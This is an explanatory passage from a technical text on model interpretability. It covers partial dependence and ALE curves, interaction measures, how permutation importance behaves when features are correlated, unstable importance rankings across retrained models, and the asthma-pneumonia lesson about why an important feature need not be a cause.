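Attributions and importance scores reduce each feature to one number, which is too little to describe how the output depends on the feature. Suppose three models each have a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and their outputs are x, −x, and twice the distance of x from zero. The output rises with x in the first model, falls in the second, and falls and then rises in the third, yet the average absolute attribution is 0.5 in all three. The sign of a single attribution doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise the output either. In the third model, a person with x = −1 has an attribution of +1 because the output there is above average, but raising x a little would lower the output.

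A single importance score also can't show whether a feature's effect depends on other features. An interaction is the part of the features' joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. It is a property of the model, unlike correlation, which is a property of the data. For example, the model 2a − 3b has no interaction, no matter how closely a and b are correlated, and the model a × b has one even if a and b are independent.

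### Partial dependence and individual curves

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To draw one for a feature j, we choose a value v, give that value to every case in the data, leave the other features as they are, and average the model's outputs. Repeating this for other values of v gives a curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other features of case i)

Marginal Shapley values use this same average for the output when only feature j is present. The curve shows whether the average output rises, falls or levels off.

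But averages can cancel. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases from the formula

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × [x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and all three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For half the cases y rises by 5 for each unit of x₂, and for the other half it falls by 5. A gradient boosting model learned this pattern, but its partial dependence plot for x₂ was almost flat, as if x₂ made no difference.

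Goldstein and colleagues therefore draw a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, other features of case i)

The partial dependence curve is the average of these. For x₂, the individual curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

An importance ranking would correctly put x₂ at the top here, tied with x₃, but it wouldn't show that the two features have an effect only in combination. For the formula without its noise, the average absolute Shapley values are 1.25 for x₂, 1.25 for x₃ and 0.1 for x₁. Someone who saw both x₂'s high score and the flat curve would at least have reason to suspect an interaction.

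Goldstein and colleagues found a milder case in a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston census tracts. The average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. They then shifted the individual curves so that all started from zero at the lowest age. The predicted price rose with age for some tracts and fell for others, and the gaps reached about 14% of the full range of prices. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, the rising ones mostly belonged to tracts with larger homes.

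If a feature has no interactions, its individual curves all have the same shape and coincide once they are centred. Any spread that remains after centring therefore comes from interactions. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in its analysis of errors. The spread doesn't identify the other feature involved, so an analyst has to try out candidates, as Goldstein and colleagues did with the number of rooms.

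### Accumulated local effects

Both kinds of curve require the model to make predictions for invented cases, and if the features are correlated, some of these cases will be unlike anything in the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with 200 cases, two features that are nearly equal in every case, and a target of x₁ + x₂². A decision tree fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at the low end because the average there included predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, which never occurred in training.

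We could instead average the model's outputs only over cases whose real x₁ is close to v. But x₂ rises along with x₁ in those cases, so the curve for x₁ would come out as roughly x₁ + x₁², which includes the effect of both features. Apley's method, accumulated local effects (ALE), avoids this by averaging differences in output:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold about equal numbers of cases.
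2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, leaving the other features alone, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval as far as v, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

As a formula,

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, other features of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of case i) ] − constant

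where the outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and the inner sum covers the nₖ cases in the interval from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. In the example, x₂² is the same in both runs and drops out of the difference. What remains is zₖ − zₖ₋₁, and adding these up gives a straight line, which is the true effect of x₁. Apley repeated a noisy version of the test 50 times with neural networks. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of use.

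ALE also needs less computation. However many intervals there are, it runs the model twice per case for one feature and four times for a pair, whereas partial dependence runs it once per case for every point on the curve or grid. With 50 points per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

Each step of an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve depends only on the cases in one interval, and Heiß and colleagues found in simulations that ALE is particularly sensitive to sample size. They also compared curves calculated from training data and from held-out data. Unlike split gain and permutation importance, the curves showed hardly any bias from the use of training data, and having more cases mattered more than using held-out data.

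When features interact strongly, ALE and partial dependence can disagree about a feature without either being wrong. Apley considers the model x₁ × x₂, where both features have a mean of zero and are positively correlated. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat because x₂ averages zero. The ALE curve is U-shaped because x₂ is usually negative where x₁ is low, so raising x₁ lowers the output, and usually positive where x₁ is high, so raising x₁ raises it. Apley calls the debate over which curve is better largely academic, since nobody should interpret a single-feature curve in isolation when the interaction is this strong.

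### Splitting a model into separate and joint effects

We can write any model as a constant, plus a separate effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each group of three, and so on:

f(x) = m₀ + Σ mⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + m₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

This is called a functional decomposition. We learn very little from the formula alone, because we can move amounts from one term to another without changing the total. For example, we could describe a × b as a pure interaction with no separate effects, or as the sum of separate effects a and b, a constant of −1 and an interaction of (a − 1)(b − 1). We need a further condition to get a single answer.

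Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, propose a condition based on partial dependence. For any set of features, the constant and all the terms that involve only those features must add up to the set's partial dependence, which is the average output when those features are fixed. They prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies this, and we can find it by subtraction. The four numbers that gave Shapley values of 7 and 0 in an earlier section come from an example by Liu and colleagues, who use them to show how. The average output is 5 with neither feature fixed, 10 with feature 1 fixed, 3 with feature 2 fixed and 12 with both:

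| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 5 |
| Separate effect of feature 1 | 10 − 5 | 5 |
| Separate effect of feature 2 | 3 − 5 | −2 |
| Interaction | 12 − 5 − 5 + 2 | 4 |

Without an interaction, the output would have been 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. It was 12, so the interaction is 4.

Hiabu and colleagues also prove that a feature's marginal Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of each pairwise interaction involving it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. For feature 1 this gives 5 + 4/2 = 7. For feature 2 it gives −2 + 4/2 = 0, because its half of the interaction cancels its separate effect.

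The same cancellation can lower a feature's importance over a whole data set, because the usual score adds up the parts before taking absolute values. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part first. For this prediction, feature 2 would then score 2 + 2 = 4 and feature 1 would score 7. These scores lose completeness, because their sum, 11, no longer equals the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

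The decomposition depends on the data as well as the model. In the a × b example, suppose a and b are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If both have a mean of 0, the separate effects are zero for everyone and the model's output comes entirely from the interaction. If both have a mean of 1, the separate effects are a − 1 and b − 1, and the interaction accounts for only a third of the variance in the output. So we need to specify the population when we describe how strongly a model's features interact, much as we need to know the baseline to interpret an attribution. Decompositions can also be defined by other conditions. ALE has its own, which can divide the same model differently when features are correlated.

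### Measuring an interaction

The H-statistic condenses the interaction between two features into one number. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define it as

H² = Σᵢ [ PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

where PDⱼₖ is the partial dependence on both features together. The sums run over the cases in the data, and each partial dependence is shifted to have a mean of zero. H² is the share of the variance in the joint effect that the two separate curves miss. For a × b it is 1 when both means are 0 and ⅓ when both are 1. A related version compares one feature with all the others at once, so an analyst can find out which features interact at all before searching for their partners.

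Because H² is a share, two features with almost no effect on the output can still have a high score. To find the interactions that matter most, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. A fitted model will also contain some interaction by chance. To estimate how much, Friedman and Popescu generate artificial data from a model without interactions, train a new model on them in the same way as the original, and calculate its H². Repeating this many times shows what values to expect when the data contain no interactions.

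Correlated features are another source of misleading interactions. If the target depends on one feature in a curved way, a tree ensemble can approximate the curve by also splitting on a second, closely correlated feature. The model may then predict very well but contain an interaction that doesn't exist in the world. The artificial data keep the original features and their correlations, so models trained on them tend to contain such interactions too, and the comparison accounts for this. Friedman and Popescu also discourage these interactions during training by favoring splits on features a tree has already used.

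Shapley interaction values measure interactions within a single prediction. For features i and j, the value is a weighted average, over every set T of the other features, of

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

With only two features, T must be the empty set, and the earlier numbers again give 12 − 10 − 3 + 5 = 4. If there is a third feature, T contains it half the time, so the pair's value also includes half of any three-way interaction.

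Unlike H², these values have a sign, but the sign can be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction (2026)* points out that a negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other, or that one switches the other off. If either of two features raises the output from 0 to 1, and having both adds nothing more, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and feature 2 has no effect except to prevent this, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 as well. The separate effects distinguish the two cases, since they are 1 and 1 for the substitutes and 1 and 0 for the switch, which is a good reason to report them with the interaction.

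### The number of terms, and how to avoid calculating most of them

The decomposition of a model with d features has 2ᵈ terms. With ten features, there are 45 pairs and 1,024 terms in all. With a hundred, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 79 million terms involving one to five features. That is too many for anyone to read, and even a single three-way interaction is hard to draw.

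Tree ensembles make the calculation easier, because a tree can create an interaction only between features that it uses on the same path. Hiabu and colleagues describe a model with two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the trees separately reduces the number of averages needed from 31 to 10, with 3 for the first tree and 7 for the second.

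FastPD, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues that calculates marginal Shapley values quickly, also works tree by tree. It produces the partial dependence for every set of features, so the whole decomposition takes almost no extra computation. In the timing test with 8,000 cases, FastPD took 1.3 seconds, while calculating the same averages directly took nearly four hours. The trees in that test were only five levels deep. The work grows exponentially with the depth of a tree and the number of features it uses, so FastPD is better suited to boosted trees, which are usually shallow, than to forests of deep trees.

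Liu and colleagues applied it to census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. They found an interaction between age and family role. At prime working age, the joint effect was slightly positive for husbands and about zero or slightly negative for wives. The path-dependent approximation gave a joint effect of zero for both.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calculates pairwise Shapley interactions for tree ensembles 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP, and higher-order ones up to 1,200 times as fast as the previous method. The code is now part of XGBoost. However, it calculates path-dependent values, which can differ between equivalent trees.

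Other models have no splits to read, so the methods for them work from samples. With language models, researchers rely on the fact that few interactions are large, which *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs (2026)* also reports. *SPEX (2025)* searches for the large ones directly. In one test, it had to explain answers that depended on up to three sentences of a longer text. In one example, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. That text was too long for the other three-way methods.

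SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. The researchers noticed that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too, a pattern that boosted trees learn easily. Their method hides random sets of words, records the language model's output each time, trains boosted trees to predict that output from which words are hidden, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the model's behaviour on an input. These descriptions reproduced its outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate with one weight per word.

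The trees are a surrogate for the language model, so their interactions may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds an optional correction that estimates the interactions in the trees' errors. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets and can handle more than 1,000 features. The correction scales less well and helps mainly with fewer than about 30 features. With more, it can add more noise than it removes unless there are very many samples.

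These methods treat each word as either present or hidden, so they can find words that interact within one text but can't plot a word's effect as a curve. The results also depend on what replaces the hidden words, as with any baseline.

### How much the curves recover

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how well single-feature curves describe a model by using them to predict its outputs. For each new case, they added up the heights of the features' curves, each read at the case's value for that feature. They did this for four kinds of model on 13 real data sets. Partial dependence curves reproduced 70% of the variance in the models' outputs and ALE curves 71%. Curves made by averaging the Shapley values of cases with similar feature values reproduced 80%.

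They then shuffled the heights along each curve. This keeps the sizes of a feature's effects, which is roughly the information in an importance score, but destroys the connection between those effects and the feature's values. The R² of the partial dependence curves fell from 0.70 to −0.65, much worse than predicting the average output for everyone.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves describes a model as well as possible without using interactions, and whatever it misses is interaction. Features in real data are rarely independent, so some of the missing 30% came from badly scaled curves. Multiplying each curve by a fitted weight raised the share of variance described to about 81%, and to 82% for the Shapley curves. So on average, at most about 18% of the variance in these models' outputs required interactions to describe.

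An average like this is no guide to a particular model. In the formula that Goldstein and colleagues used, the interaction between x₂ and x₃ produces more than 99% of the non-noise variance, and single-feature curves recover almost none of it. Adding the surface for that pair would recover nearly all of it. The complete decomposition reproduces a model's outputs exactly, so it includes every relationship between inputs that affects those outputs. But it describes the model's behaviour, not how the model works inside.

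## Correlated features and rankings that change on retraining

Even a complete decomposition describes only one trained model. If we train again on the same data with a different random seed, the new model may predict equally well but rely more on some features and less on others than the first did. Correlated features make this likely, because a model can get much the same information from any of them.

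### Two copies of one feature

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical copies of a feature with variance 1, and the target equals this feature. One model predicts with x₁ alone, and another with ½x₁ + ½x₂. Both predict perfectly, but their permutation importances, measured as the increase in mean squared error, differ. In the first model, shuffling x₁ replaces each value with one from an unrelated case. The average squared difference between two unrelated values is twice the variance, so x₁ scores 2, while x₂ scores 0 because the model doesn't use it. In the second model, shuffling either copy moves the prediction only half as far, which makes the squared error a quarter as large, so each copy scores 0.5.

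These scores are correct for both models, but the second pair is easy to misread. They add up to 1, although the model depends entirely on the copies. If ten copies shared the weight equally, each would score only 0.02, and dropping all the low-scoring features would remove all the information the model uses. Scores can also be far too high. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ also predicts perfectly, and its copies score 18 and 8.

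Features that overlap without being identical can mask each other's importance in the same way. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to identify three types of wheat from seven measurements of their seeds. Compactness helps to distinguish the types, but its importance score was almost zero because it is calculated from area and perimeter, which the forest also had.

### Shuffling creates impossible cases

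The three models above agree whenever x₁ equals x₂, as it always does in the data. They disagree only when the copies differ, and shuffling one copy creates such cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose features include gender and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

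The model's outputs for such cases depend on how it extrapolates to regions where it had no training data. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases in which the target was x₁ plus a little noise, while x₂ had no effect on the target but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Shuffling x₂ produces cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, which hardly occur in the data. Each tree still assigns such a case to a leaf and predicts the average outcome of the training cases there. Depending on the tree's splits, those may be cases in which both features are low or cases in which both are high. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes the forest's prediction, and x₂ gets a positive score. A hundred neural networks trained on data of the same kind disagreed with each other much more in the empty regions than where there were data.

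In a larger simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated. Five features, including these two, had a weight of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order because it extends the same straight line into the empty regions. So correlation can lower a feature's score, when other features carry the same information, or raise it, when the model extrapolates badly, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

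### Conditional permutation

One response is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, describe a common version:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract these predictions from the feature's real values, which leaves a residual for each case.
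3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the new values and measure the increase in error.

The new values stay close to those predicted from the other features, so a pregnant man is much less likely to appear. For a linear model with squared error, Hooker and Mentch show that the score is twice the squared weight times the variance of the residuals. If two normally distributed features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the residual variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A feature with a weight of 1 then scores 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary shuffling.

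Identical copies have no residuals, so both score 0 in every model, including the one that uses x₁ alone. A conditional score measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that x₁, with a weight of 1, should score about 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. A feature with a weight of 0.5 scores higher, at about 0.044. Both scores are correct, but a reader who treats them as the sizes of the features' effects will rank the two features in the wrong order.

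Removing a feature and retraining the model measures something similar. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that the increase in error is about half the conditional score, so the two methods rank features alike. They also tried shuffling a feature and then retraining, using hourly bicycle rental records. Temperature looked important in the original forest but quite unimportant after retraining, so the remaining features must contain most of the same information. Retraining is useful for deciding which data to collect, but it doesn't show how much the original forest relied on temperature.

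Shuffling residuals can still produce impossible values. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and its predicted value for a case is 0.98, any residual above 0.02 will push it above 1. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore use the ranks of each feature's values to convert it to a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back, so that every new value lies within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal, though real data may not meet this condition.

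The correction can greatly change a feature's score. In a linear regression with interactions for Boston house prices, the share of land zoned for large plots had a permutation importance of about 220. The variance of the prices was only about 84, so the model with that feature shuffled did much worse than predicting the average price everywhere. The restricted shuffle reduced the score to 0.72. The regression's SHAP values had the same fault. For one home worth 8.8 on the data's price scale, the model predicted 6.0, but the attribution for property tax was 448, and the invented cases used to calculate it included a predicted price of −1,000. A random forest's scores changed much less, as one would expect, since its predictions are averages of real prices and can't go outside their range.

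### Grouping

Correlated features can also be scored as a group. If we shuffle both copies in the same order, so that they stay equal, the error rises by 2 in each of the three models, including 3x₁ − 2x₂, although the individual scores vary from 0 to 18. Hooker and Mentch recommend checking pairs in this way, preferably with retraining, and point out that a joint score can't be calculated from the individual ones.

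Zhou and colleagues use groups of correlated features to score single features. They remove all the features correlated with the one being scored, train one forest with that feature and one without it, and take the difference in accuracy as its importance. Each copy's score then includes all the accuracy it adds when the other copy is absent. The next table compares the methods on the two copies, using squared error throughout.

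| Method | Model using x₁ alone | Model using half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one copy | 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ | 0.5 for each |
| Shuffle one copy's residuals | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Remove one copy and retrain | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Remove both, then retrain with one | 1 for each | 1 for each |
| Shuffle both together | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair |

Only the first row distinguishes the two models. The other rows are more stable because they leave out how each model divides its reliance between the copies.

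Grouping correlated features also requires deciding which features belong together. On the wheat data, Zhou and colleagues first found a separate set of correlated features for each measurement, and the importance of the seed's groove length rose considerably. When they then divided the measurements into fixed clusters, groove length was grouped with seed length but not with area and perimeter, with which it is also correlated. Its score did not rise because those two measurements continued to mask its importance.

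### The Bank of England staff experiment

Cickovic and Serafino tested how much ordinary correlations between features reduce the reliability of feature importance in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. (The views are their own, not the Bank's.) They generated two data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features each, and made the target a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one data set and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data.

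They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each data set, and ranked the features by SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. For the top ten features, they compared each ranking with the order of the true coefficients using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. They repeated everything 500 times.

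With independent features, all four methods came close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three features that most influenced the target dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they judged the methods against the formula that generated the data, which a trained model may not have learned. Suppose a forest splits on a feature with a true coefficient of zero because it is correlated with one that matters. A high score for that feature would describe the forest correctly but count as an error in the experiment. The results therefore combine errors in the explanations with differences between the models and the data. Hooker and Mentch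 separate the two for permutation importance by calculating its scores on the true linear formula. There, it ranks features with equal variance by their coefficients, however strongly the features are correlated.

An agreement of 0.3 to 0.8 is a serious warning for anyone who uses such rankings to learn about the data, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. A second comparison, with the feature effects in each fitted model, would have shown this. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance by group, though they admit that defining meaningful groups can become a separate research task.

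### The range of importance over good models

Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, for data that many different models fit about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this into a way of measuring importance. They start with a reference model, which could be a flowchart that an emergency department already uses to predict the severity of injuries. The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen kind that predicts nearly as well:

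R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models, L is the error, and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. Fisher and colleagues think of the set as the models an analyst might have arrived at by, say, cleaning the data differently or choosing other features.

Model class reliance is the range from a feature's lowest to its highest importance across the models in the set. For the two copies, let F be the linear models whose weights are not negative. With ε = 0, only models whose weights add up to 1 qualify, and the importance of x₁ runs from 0 to 2. If we accept an extra error of 0.01, the top of the range rises to 2.2. If we also allow negative weights, the importance has no upper limit, because 3x₁ − 2x₂ and more extreme models now qualify.

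A low minimum means that some good model can do without the feature, and a high minimum means that no good model in the class can. The range is therefore better evidence about the data than a single model's score, though a different class might contain a good model that doesn't need the feature. The range for one feature also doesn't show how reliance on it depends on reliance on other features. Both copies have a minimum of 0, but no good model can ignore both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore keeps each good model's scores for all features together. For the copies with non-negative weights, the pairs of scores form a curve from (2, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 2), so a model that relies less on one copy relies more on the other.

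*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets were not stable across data samples, so using many models does not remove the uncertainty from limited data.

### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on rankings. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model. A stable ranking is the same for all the models, and a complete one puts every pair in order without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions adding up.)

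The theorem assumes only that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher in at least one model and k scores higher in at least one other. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it must rank j above k for every model, including one in which k scores higher. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank k above j, which is a contradiction.

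The proof assumes nothing about trees, neural networks or Shapley values, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. It is very short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise. If two models rank two features in opposite orders, no single order matches both. The practical question is when good models disagree in this way.

Rankings from retrained models must disagree if two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping x₁ and x₂ would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping their roles in any model gives another model that predicts equally well but has the two importance scores reversed. For example, a model that uses x₁ alone has a counterpart that uses x₂ alone. If training is equally likely to produce a model or its counterpart, each feature should rank higher about half the time, and any fixed order will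 be wrong for about half the models.

Correlation alone is not enough to make two features change rank when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues trained models on 32,581 Lending Club loans, in which borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age always ranked higher because it contributed about three times as much. The paper's subtitle, "No Feature Ranking Is Faithful, Stable, and Complete Under Collinearity", is therefore broader than what the theorem establishes. It is also unclear how much two features must differ for their order to be stable. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 change order in 48% of comparisons in one of the paper's simulations, but never in another.

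### Results that need more assumptions

Caraker and colleagues also try to predict how unequal the scores of two equally useful features will be. They argue that in gradient boosting, the feature the first tree uses captures the information the two share. Later trees fit the remaining errors, so the other feature can contribute only its unshared fraction, 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the features. If importance is also proportional to the number of splits, the first feature's score should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

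They compared this formula with the numbers of splits in real boosted models:

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees three levels deep | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees six levels deep | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The formula gives values that are far too high for strongly correlated features. Caraker and colleagues add a correction for the limited information that one split can capture. This improves the fit for the simplest trees, but they advise treating all such figures as rough predictions. The assumption that importance is proportional to the number of splits is also only approximate. In trees six levels deep, the standard deviation of importance per split across features was about two thirds of the average.

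Lean has checked that the formula follows from these assumptions, but it can't check whether boosting software satisfies them. The core theorem doesn't depend on them, so their poor fit doesn't weaken it.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature had the higher average absolute SHAP value. At least one pair was unstable in 52 of the data sets (68%). The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

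The 68% figure counts data sets with at least one unstable pair of features, not those where the "most important feature" changes, as the paper's introduction describes it. The unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, including among features that hardly matter, and data sets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable. Caraker and colleagues call the figure conservative because testing only 20 models will miss many unstable pairs near the threshold. Such pairs can be missed, but others can be counted by mistake. By their own calculation, a pair on which only 5% of models disagree has a 7.5% chance of being counted, so a data set with many such pairs will probably have at least one counted by chance.

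In one data set of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the importance ranking changed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time because their importance differed clearly. Of all 435 pairs, 37% were unstable by the 10% criterion. Part of this instability came from using different test cases for each model. When every model had the same training and test cases, 23% of pairs were unstable.

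Changing the explanation method doesn't avoid the problem. In another comparison on the tumour data, 41% of feature pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance. With neural networks and KernelSHAP, 87% were unstable. KernelSHAP's random sampling caused little of this instability, since repeating it on a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable. A fixed random seed makes the ranking repeatable, but only by hiding the other models that training could have produced. Even with XGBoost's own randomness switched off, leaving out a random fifth of the rows changed the order of many pairs.

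### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training perhaps 25 models with different seeds, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averaging the results across models. The averages for interchangeable features converge to the same number, so the ranking should show them as tied. This makes the ranking more stable, but it no longer orders every pair of features.

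With a limited number of models, the two averages will almost never be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a test. For each pair, we take the difference between the scores in every model, and divide the average difference by its standard error:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, Caraker and colleagues report a tie. Strictly speaking, such a tie means that the models have not shown a difference, and more models may reveal one.

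Ranking two features correctly at least 95% of the time requires averaging M ≈ 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true difference between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For tumour perimeter and area, Δ is about 0.15σ, so M must be about 120. When 25 models were averaged, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons. It never changed when 50 were averaged, but only 50 models were available, so every average presumably contained the same ones.

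Averaging describes what a training procedure tends to produce and, like MDI+, can misdescribe the model in use. In a simulation with 25 lending models, Caraker and colleagues found that for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. The reason most often switched between salary and bonus. Averaging gave every applicant a stable answer, with some income features tied. But if the lender's model uses salary and ignores bonus, an applicant who is told that both counted equally has been misinformed.

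## Why an important feature need not be a cause

An applicant who learns that a lender's model relies on salary still doesn't know what a pay rise would do. Anyone with access to the model can enter a higher salary, leave the other inputs unchanged, and measure how much the score changes. But an actual pay rise might come with a smaller bonus, which would change another input too. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether the pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay, because that depends on the applicant's finances.

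Researchers who study cause and effect write do(X = x) for setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X is x. X can be either the salary entered into the model or the person's actual salary. Janzing and colleagues kept the two apart so that they could calculate attributions without knowing anything about causes in the world. Because these attributions don't use such knowledge, even a perfect one does not show what would happen if somebody changed the actual salary.

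### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

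The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

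The rule was therefore right about who would die under the care that hospitals were providing. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model that includes this pattern. Deciding whom to send home requires a different number, the risk without hospital treatment. Some invented figures show the difference:

| | Risk of death with usual care | Risk of death if sent home |
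|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 25% |
| No asthma | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on hospital records could learn the first column perfectly but not the second, because the records include hardly any asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. If a hospital then sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it would start with the asthma patients and make them five times as likely to die. Asthma may even have been a cause of survival in these records, since it got people into intensive care, but sending them home would take that care away.

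An accurate attribution method would have given asthma a negative score, which might have alerted a doctor. An importance ranking that omitted the sign would probably have reassured the doctors, because they expected asthma to matter.

Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could see the weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They also knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. This caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The absence of a certain blood test lowered it too, although skipping the test would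 not protect anyone. Presumably, doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

### A useful feature that carries no information

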